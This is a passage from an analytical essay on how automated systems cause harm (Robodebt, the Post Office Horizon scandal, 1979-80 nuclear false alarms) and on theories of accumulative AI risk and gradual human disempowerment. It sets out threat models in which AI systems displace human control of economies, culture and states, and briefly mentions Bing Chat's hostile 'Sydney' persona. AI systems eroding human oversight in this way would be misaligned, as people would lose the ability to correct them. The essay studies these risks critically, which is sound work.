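The best-documented case of harm from automated public decisions is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office and wrote to people whose records didn't seem to match. If they did not supply other evidence, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

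Income averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. Suppose someone earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claimed benefits only while out of work. Averaging spreads her $26,000 income evenly, at $1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. She was entitled to the full $550 in each fortnight without work, but someone earning $1,000 would have been entitled to only $125. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and a total debt of $5,525, even though she was paid the correct amount.

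Staff had used averaging before, but on a much smaller scale. They had usually made their own inquiries first, which could include asking employers for pay records. The new scheme left that work to the recipients, many of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. The government used averaging to pursue about 433,000 people for more than A$1.7 billion that they did not lawfully owe.

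The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. It also found that lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014 that the scheme's income averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal to cabinet did not disclose that new legislation was needed.

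Recipients complained and staff raised concerns almost from the start. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed his rulings nor applied them to other people's debts. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them. The commission found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

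Robodebt is only partly a case of drift. Ministers and officials decided to introduce it, some of them knew about the legal problem, and others avoided finding out. Rasmussen's picture of well-meaning people slowly losing their safety margin does not describe that conduct. The transfer of decisions to an automated process describes the scheme better. A rough method that staff had used with some caution became the sole basis for thousands of debts, and the people who might have noticed the absurd results no longer looked at each case. Automation did not make the scheme unlawful, but it let officials repeat an unlawful calculation on a scale that staff could not have reached by hand.

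Robodebt's calculation was ordinary arithmetic. The program did not learn from data or plan, and hardly anyone would call it AI by current standards. It was misaligned in the broad sense, because it measured average income when the law required income in each fortnight. A more capable program with the same instructions would have produced the same debts.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied from 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015.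 Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result. He also concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have known the system was faulty.

People gave Horizon's output authority, although the system did not recommend prosecutions and, like Robodebt, was neither an agent nor advanced AI. The Post Office investigated the supposed thefts, brought many of the prosecutions itself and was also the supposed victim, so it had little reason to doubt Horizon's accounts. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster had to produce that evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. Subpostmasters' complaints could also look like excuses.

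In a statement on the inquiry's first volume, the Post Office (2025) accepted that the scandal was "not one event" and that many people's choices over two decades had caused the harm. That sounds like drift, but it is also a convenient account for an organization whose leaders may face individual criticism. The inquiry has not yet published its own explanation. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that the remaining five volumes were some months away, partly because he must first send warnings to the people he intends to criticize. Until they are published, it is uncertain how much of the scandal resulted from gradual deference to the software and how much from people who knew it was unreliable.

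### AI in public decisions today

In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another Australian automated system that followed fixed rules, which could cancel the payments of jobseekers who missed their obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling. Nobody updated the software, and between April 2022 and July 2024 it cancelled the payments of 964 people whose circumstances no official had considered. This is far fewer people than Robodebt affected, and the government stopped such cancellations before the Ombudsman reported. But they continued while the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt and for a year after it reported, so that scandal did not prevent a smaller version in the same policy area.

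Newer systems make predictions or read documents, and there is less evidence about how they affect decisions. In January 2026 the US Medicare program, which insures older Americans, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are justified before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must make any recommendation to refuse payment, but the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to make refusal quick and easy. The trial is too new to show whether the clinicians exercise independent judgment.

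Oversight often lags behind the software. A September 2025 report listed by MIT covers software that helps doctors make decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system. The report recommends new oversight roles, closer monitoring and better use of lessons from past failures, so that the department can find problems before they cause harm. In Leveson's terms, these proposals aim to repair feedback.

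Several laws now require a human decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a qualified health professional make any decision that care is not medically necessary. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead permits more fully automated decisions but requires safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention.

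Requiring a human decision does little if the human only approves what the software produces. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the policies can make matters worse by making unsound tools seem legitimate, much as Dekker's protective structures do.

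In 2023 the EU's highest court partly closed this gap by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. The test is who determines the outcome in practice, so adding a signature is not enough to avoid it. A regulator could apply the same idea to public agencies by measuring how often officials overrule the software, how long they take, and how often they catch errors that the regulator has planted. A low rate of overruling would not by itself prove that officials had stopped deciding, since good software should seldom need correction. Failure to catch planted errors would be much stronger evidence.

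### How long correction took

The obvious objection is that Robodebt and Horizon were both eventually corrected. Courts ruled against the government and the Post Office, public inquiries exposed what had happened, and victims received compensation. If institutions can recover from failures this serious, drift may cause injustice without leading to anything worse.

Correction was slow, especially in Britain. Australia's Robodebt scheme had operated for about four years before the government conceded in the Federal Court, in November 2019, that one recipient's debt was invalid. The Royal Commission reported almost four years later, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. In December 2019, two decades after the Post Office introduced its Horizon software, the High Court in London ruled that the system had been unreliable. Parliament overturned most of the remaining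 Horizon convictions in 2024.

The response to the Post Office Horizon scandal is still unfinished. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people and settled 87 percent of the Horizon claims it had received by the end of September 2026. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports slow progress in reviewing about 100 further prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) brought with the Post Office's support. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending criminal charges.

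Neither institution corrected itself. The Australian government conceded only after Victoria Legal Aid had helped recipients to sue. The High Court ruled on Horizon because 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, brought a joint suit funded by outside investors. Many convictions stood even after the claimants had won. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, writes that the campaign accelerated dramatically once the television channel ITV had broadcast a drama about it, more than four years after the judgment. The inquiry that followed the litigation involved 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses who gave evidence in person, and nearly 2.3 million pages of documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

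In both the Robodebt and Horizon cases, correction relied on victims who kept fighting, lawyers and journalists who took them seriously, and judges who could order documents to be disclosed. All of them were outside the institution and could judge its software for themselves. In Robodebt, a payslip and a calculator were enough to show the mistake. Establishing Horizon's faults took expert witnesses and a long trial, and the errors of a large machine-learning model could be even harder to demonstrate in an individual case.

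The two scandals are also poor evidence of how often correction works, since people know about them only because it succeeded. A system that wrongly refused small sums to people who never appealed would leave no judgment or inquiry to study. The Post Office's earlier program, Capture, may be an example. Some branches used it between 1992 and 2000, but investigators reported only in 2024 that it too had probably been faulty. The government opened a compensation scheme in 2025.

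## How accumulated harm could become an existential catastrophe

The Robodebt and Horizon scandals ruined many lives, but people outside the responsible institutions eventually stopped them. An argument from failures like these to an existential catastrophe requires three further premises. The harm must do severe damage across most of the world. The failures must happen at the same time, so that the people and institutions that would normally help are also in trouble, and the loss must be irreversible.

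Evidence for one of these premises is not evidence for the others. The *Challenger* disaster killed seven astronauts, which was irreversible, but its effects were not global. The CrowdStrike outage stopped millions of computers across much of the world at almost the same time, but nearly all of them were working again within ten days.

### The nuclear false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Organizational theorists have come closest to an existential conclusion in their work on nuclear weapons. These weapons can already destroy cities on other continents, so theorists only have to explain how an ordinary fault could lead someone to launch them.

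The US missile warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and radars to track the missiles. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed most of the data. It sent its results to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software that simulated such an attack had somehow fed into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The Archive rejects the common story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

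*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed two further false alarms for the US Senate. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

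At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more missiles. NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

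Even so, because the alert procedure was still running, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD recreated the conditions of 3 June to find the fault. The false warning returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and starting the engines did not commit anyone to an attack. Their figures give this some support. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, but only four of the next, more serious kind. They have never held the final kind, which would have included the president.

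Congress's auditors at GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, were less reassured. They testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of that testimony, adds that false events were still occurring. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because bombers can take off too early even when no one is about to order an attack.

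### Sagan's explanation

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with that of the high-reliability school, and sided more with Perrow. A similarly titled conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why organizations that manage these weapons cannot be perfectly safe. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several things to fail together. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. Members' own narrow interests also limit how much they learn from accidents.

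The June 1980 alarms illustrate how extra safety devices can introduce new failures. The test messages were a safeguard against a broken line, but a faulty circuit turned them into false attack warnings. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other command posts.

Sagan devotes a chapter to a more alarming case from 1968, when a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. The bomber's crew had been watching the base so that they could report whether an attack had destroyed it if communications failed. Had the bomber hit the base and set off a bomb, the United States would have lost contact with both while detecting a nuclear explosion, so the backup would have seemed to confirm an attack.

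Evidence also supports Sagan's claim about learning. Officials blamed a cheap chip and a misplaced tape, while GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* found poor management and computers unsuited to the task. But the organizations did learn something. NORAD had launched fighters in November 1979 but launched none in June 1980. After June it changed the format of its test messages, and SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with sensor data before alerting the bombers.

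### What decades without nuclear war show

One objection to Sagan is that no false alarm has ever started a nuclear war. This record is evidence against very high estimates of the risk. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one until now would be only about 2 percent.

The record is much less useful for distinguishing between lower risks. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is about 46 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent, and about 93 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who initially thought these two estimates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The difference matters because a war within a century is more likely than not at the higher risk, but has about a 10 percent chance at the lower one.

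The safeguards may have held in the near misses because the alarms came at good moments, which would make their success weaker evidence that they are reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tension between the superpowers was low in November 1979, so officers doubted the warning from the start. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that they might have been more inclined to believe it during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

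Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one was unusual enough for US officers to convene a threat assessment conference. Less than three months later, the faulty circuit began generating false reports of submarine launches.

A made-up example shows why rare crises could matter so much. Suppose a false alarm causes a war only if it gets past three independent checks. In calm times each check fails once in 100 alarms, so all three fail once in a million. In a crisis each fails one time in five, so all three fail once in 125. If only 1 percent of false alarms happen in a crisis, the average risk per alarm is still about 80 times the calm figure. Almost all of the danger comes from crises, and a long record of harmless alarms in calm times is little evidence of how the checks would perform in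 one. The example illustrates the premise of simultaneous failure on a small scale, because the same political conditions would weaken every check that depends on human judgment.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown relied on those checks when he assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. The Soviet Union later built a system, Perimeter, that gave people a smaller role. If it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the order to fire. Taking people out of such decisions would remove the safeguard that worked in 1980.

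Even a nuclear war would not establish the last premise. A launch is irreversible in that nobody can call the missiles back, but an existential catastrophe requires that survivors never recover. Sagan's history supports the claim that organizations could start such a war by accident, but leaves open whether humanity could recover.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argue that research on existential risk focuses too much on hazards, the direct causes of harm, such as an asteroid impact or a hostile machine. Disaster researchers also study vulnerability, meaning how easily a hazard harms a society, and exposure, meaning what lies within the hazard's reach. Liu, Lauta and Maas think that several weaknesses that look too dull to count as existential risks could interact to produce an existential outcome.

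In the June 1980 alarms, the hazard was a faulty circuit. The vulnerabilities included test messages that resembled real warnings and a rule requiring SAC to alert its bombers at any sign of attack. The exposure was everyone within range of the weapons. NORAD and SAC reduced the vulnerability without having to predict which circuit would fail next.

This is a useful correction to accounts limited to single causes large enough to destroy humanity, but it also makes exaggeration easier. Almost any social problem makes a society somewhat more vulnerable, so calling one a contributor to existential risk is not very informative without an explanation of how much it contributes and why the resulting loss would be permanent.

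### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI. The conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate.

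In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes the harm, can reach almost every part of society, and gains power with each step. In the accumulative hypothesis, many unrelated AI systems cause local harm. Each system affects only some parts of society, and the catastrophe develops as their effects interact and reinforce one another.

Kasirzadeh divides the process into four stages:

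1. A perturbation starts the trouble. This might be a bug in one AI model.
2. The effects propagate through a network, as when the failure of one power station disturbs the rest of the grid.
3. The effects compound or cascade. One AI system's error may grow as others build on it, or a disturbance may return to its source and make the original problem worse.
4. The system passes a threshold and changes abruptly. Her comparison is a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

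There is evidence for the earlier stages. The Flash Crash went through the first three within minutes, and the market had recovered most of its losses by three o'clock. The last stage is harder to support, because even when a system crosses a real threshold, the change can be reversible, as when a collapsed electrical grid is restarted.

### The perfect storm scenario

To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 in a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

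By then, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power and communication systems. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

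The catastrophe begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which hinders attempts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

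The scenario does not require superintelligence, but it relies on human attackers. Criminals exploit the household devices, people with malicious aims design the pathogens, and states or armed groups start the wars. Kasirzadeh describes the attack on the power grids as "orchestrated", though she does not say by whom. The reliance on attackers is consistent with her hypothesis, which allows any kind of triggering event, but it means the scenario does not show how accidents and institutional decay could cause the catastrophe without anyone intending serious harm.

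The attack also matters to the argument because grids on different continents do not normally fail together, but attackers can bring them down at the same time. An accident would need a common cause to do the same, such as a faulty update to software that all the grids use. The CrowdStrike outage makes that conceivable, but someone would have to show that the grids share such software and that their operators could not run them without it.

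### Whether interconnection makes collapse permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without causing extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization, so a collapse in one region can quickly affect all the others. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

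This reply supports global reach and, to some extent, simultaneous failure, but it does little to show that the harm would be irreversible. Connections between countries can also bring help, as they did during COVID-19. Researchers in several countries developed vaccines within a year, and manufacturers relied on international supply chains to produce them. The pandemic killed millions of people, but the economies it disrupted did not collapse permanently.

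A better argument for Kasirzadeh's conclusion would be that a global collapse leaves nobody outside to help. When earlier civilizations fell, their neighbours often survived and kept much of their knowledge. If every country failed at once, those that depend on imported parts and specialized skills might find it very hard to rebuild.

That is a good reason to expect a slow recovery but a weaker reason to expect none, since the earliest civilizations developed with no outside help and far less knowledge. Survivors might lack the easily mined coal and ore that earlier societies used, but they would have books, tools and large amounts of refined metal in the ruins. Anyone who argues that civilization would never recover has to explain why these advantages would never be enough.

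The other objection Kasirzadeh discusses is that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic and helps identify what to monitor. She proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, and that researchers test the hypothesis with simulations.

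A realistic hypothesis is not necessarily testable. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work. Without those values, a defender could describe any number of years without a collapse as years of hidden accumulation. Recovery times would provide a better test. Some ecosystems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If AI is wearing down society's resilience similarly, hospitals, markets and power grids should take increasingly long to recover from disruptions of the same size. Faster recovery would count against the hypothesis.

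### A toy model of resilience

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on repair. Suppose that a society's resilience starts at 100 points and can never exceed that. Each year, AI-related harms remove 6 points and repairs restore 4. After t years, resilience is

R(t) = 100 − (6 − 4)t.

Suppose also that a severe shock removes 40 points, and that society collapses if its resilience reaches zero. After ten years resilience is 80, and the shock would reduce it to 40. After 30 years resilience is already down to 40, and the same shock would cause a collapse. The earlier decline in resilience would explain most of the collapse.

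So far the model supports the accumulative hypothesis, but changing the rate of repair changes the result completely.

| Harm per year | Repair per year | When a shock of 40 causes collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3 | After 20 years |
| 6 | 4 | After 30 years |
| 6 | 5 | After 60 years |
| 6 | 6 | Never |
| 12 | 8 | After 15 years |
| 12 | 12 | Never |

Even if the harms double, society remains safe from this shock as long as people repair the damage fast enough to keep up. A long list of harms from AI therefore does not show that resilience is falling without evidence of how quickly people repair the damage.

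The repair rate would probably not stay constant. Kasirzadeh expects a society's capacity to correct itself to shrink as disruptions accumulate. Suppose, then, that each year's repair equals 4 percent of the remaining resilience. Repair still starts at 4 points, but it falls as resilience falls, and the shock becomes fatal after about 20 years instead of 30.

Damage can also prompt people to repair more. Suppose instead that each year they restore 12 percent of the lost resilience. Resilience then falls towards 50 and levels off, because at that point repair equals the 6 points of new damage. The shock never causes a collapse.

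Some failures lead to better safeguards. US regulators strengthened their trading halts after the Flash Crash, and CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after its outage. But staff who rely on software can lose the skills they would need to work without it. The argument for accumulative risk requires such losses to outweigh the improvements across most of society for decades, and nobody has measured whether they do.

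The model also doesn't cover what happens after collapse. Suppose resilience reaches zero but people still repair 4 points a year. If the harms then stop, perhaps because the AI systems that caused them have lost their electricity, resilience returns to 100 after 25 years. If the harms continue at 6 points a year, it never recovers.

In the version where repair is a percentage of remaining resilience, a society with no resilience left repairs nothing, so its collapse is permanent. But that result comes from the assumption that a collapsed society has no capacity to repair. If a single region kept even a little of that capacity, recovery could begin there.

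### Catastrophe and failed recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki treat failed recovery as a separate step from catastrophe. Under their definition, survivors recover if they have enough capacity for a viable human future. That future could look very different from the present, and survivors need not restore today's governments, companies or technologies.

Even a very long collapse may be recoverable, so anyone who calls a loss permanent has to identify what is preventing recovery and explain why that obstacle would last.

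One way accumulated harm could become an existential catastrophe is through the loss of coordination. A society may still have engineers, equipment and knowledge but be unable to bring them together, because communications have failed or nobody agrees on who is in charge. Failures can then reinforce one another. For example, broken communications can delay the crews who would repair them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that local coordination may survive the loss of national or global coordination. The perfect storm scenario gives good reasons to expect governments to stop cooperating, but weaker reasons to expect that no town or region could organize itself for generations.

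Shared dependence is another possible way for accumulated harm to become an existential catastrophe. Prevention and recovery often rely on the same staff, power supplies and communication networks, so one failure could both cause the catastrophe and disable the plans for recovering from it. A hospital has some protection against this if its paper records and backup generators work without the network, but not if it keeps its emergency plan on the same servers as everything else.

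Separating the two steps also affects how one should judge safety measures, because a measure can reduce the risk of permanent loss while lowering the share of catastrophes from which humanity recovers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a global catastrophe and that five of those 100 end in permanent loss, so humanity recovers from 95 percent of catastrophes. If a safety measure prevents 50 of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones, 49 catastrophes remain, of which four end in permanent loss. The recovery rate falls to about 92 percent, although the number of futures with permanent loss has dropped from five to four.

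## Gradual disempowerment: losing human influence without a takeover

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account ends in a collapse, so its defenders have to explain why survivors would never recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires no collapse. The economy grows and governments keep working, but they need people less and less, and people gradually lose the ability to influence them.

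### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, whether or not it is just. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
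3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems become increasingly misaligned together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive.

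The first claim is hard to deny as a rough generalization. Robodebt, which pursued false debts calculated from a crude average, is a small example of the fourth. Most of the dispute is about the second and third.

The argument rests on the large assumption that AI will outcompete people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. But it does not require a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. The harm could occur even if every AI pursued exactly the objectives its user wanted, which makes this a sociotechnical account even though it involves many capable agents.

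### Explicit and implicit control

People exert explicit control over an institution when they deliberately steer it, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for it. Implicit control comes from the institution's need for people. A ruler who cares nothing for his subjects still needs workers healthy enough to produce something he can tax, and soldiers who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control matters more and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

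One objection is that people are often unprotected even when others depend on their labour. Slaveholders in the American South depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and used violence to get it. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold their work, leave or rebel. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour, but reply that this reliance still limited such abuses, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

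The reply is compatible with the third claim, since even a weak limit may be worth having. But dependence may explain only part of why some societies treat people well. Laws, moral beliefs and political movements also explain some of it, and they might outlast the need for human labour.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. The figures overlap because they count the same economy, once by what people buy and once by what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues infer that the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the customer has wages to spend.

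If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and without a great deal of redistribution they would also lose much of their influence as customers. Several pressures besides the competition for speed push companies to automate. A trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for software. Students who expect a job to disappear will not train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

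Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through the arrival of tractors, assembly lines and computers. This is good evidence that automation does not usually make workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, whereas AI could do that other work too. The historical record cannot settle this, because they claim that AI differs from every technology in it.

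Rising wages would not rule out gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While some essential jobs, including physical ones, still need people, the workers who do them could have a lot of bargaining power, so much depends on how long that need lasts.

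Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose total spending today is 100 units, of which people direct 70. If the total grows to 2,000 units and people's spending doubles to 140, they have twice as much to spend but direct only 7 percent of the total.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. If incomes doubled but AI companies' demand for land and energy tripled the price of necessities, people could afford a third less of them than before, even if entertainment were almost free.

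### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and habits compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and methods of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited the damage.

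AI could remove that limit if it wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch, or if AI systems became much of the audience. It could also speed up the search for addictive or divisive material, leaving people less time to learn to resist it. Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

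The main example of machine-assisted culture is not very convincing. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a model from a different company can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so people still did most of the selecting.

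### The state

States depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that treats their families badly risks a coup. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law.

AI could weaken all of these. If the government got most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies, it would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. Automated surveillance and weapons would not refuse orders, and might stop a protest before it began. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians choosing among options they did not write and could not properly assess.

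Kulveit and colleagues support the point about taxes with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one despite large oil revenues. A country with strong institutions may therefore keep them after its government gains another source of money. Still, Norway's government also depends on workers, taxpayers and human police, so its experience is weak evidence about a state that could do without all of them.

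### How each system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can work against people as easily as it can protect them. Voters can elect a government to regulate companies that stop serving people, and the public can turn against a government that becomes oppressive. But for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking.

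They also argue that using one system to repair another can move the problem without solving it. If the government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can keep spending, but they come to rely on the government for their livelihood at a time when it relies less on them. A government with the power to keep harmful AI content out of the culture could use that power to control what citizens hear about the government. Strengthening democracy would help people control the state, but would also leave the state more exposed to whatever manipulates voters.

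The same incentives also act on all three systems at once. Companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to use more AI, so there may be no working system left to correct the others. Andrew Critch's "production web" is a related scenario in which automated companies trade mainly with one another.

### Why the loss might be permanent

Unlike accumulative risk, gradual disempowerment does not require a shock or a failed recovery. Blackouts, market crashes and hospital failures could decline every year while people lost their influence.

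Gradual disempowerment also has a better explanation of why its outcome would be permanent. A working economy that benefits from excluding people would put pressure on anyone who tried to bring them back. People would also have lost the means to reverse the change, since workers whom nobody needs cannot gain much by striking, and protesters cannot persuade an automated police force to change sides.

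If every AI system does what some person wants, then some people are still in charge. That outcome could be terrible, but it looks more like oligarchy than the disempowerment of humanity. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests how even the people at the top could lose control. A company's board might overrule its AI's strategy and then see the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. The board could still give orders, but few boards would accept such losses.

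This is plausible for a company with strong competitors. It is less plausible for a government or a monopoly that can survive being inefficient, so the claim that all of humanity would lose power depends on competition staying intense almost everywhere.

Some people might not regard the result as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Evidence about AI can't settle whether that loss is as bad as extinction, because the question is about values. There is much less room for disagreement about the absolute version, in which people can't feed themselves.

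### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in how people already use AI. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

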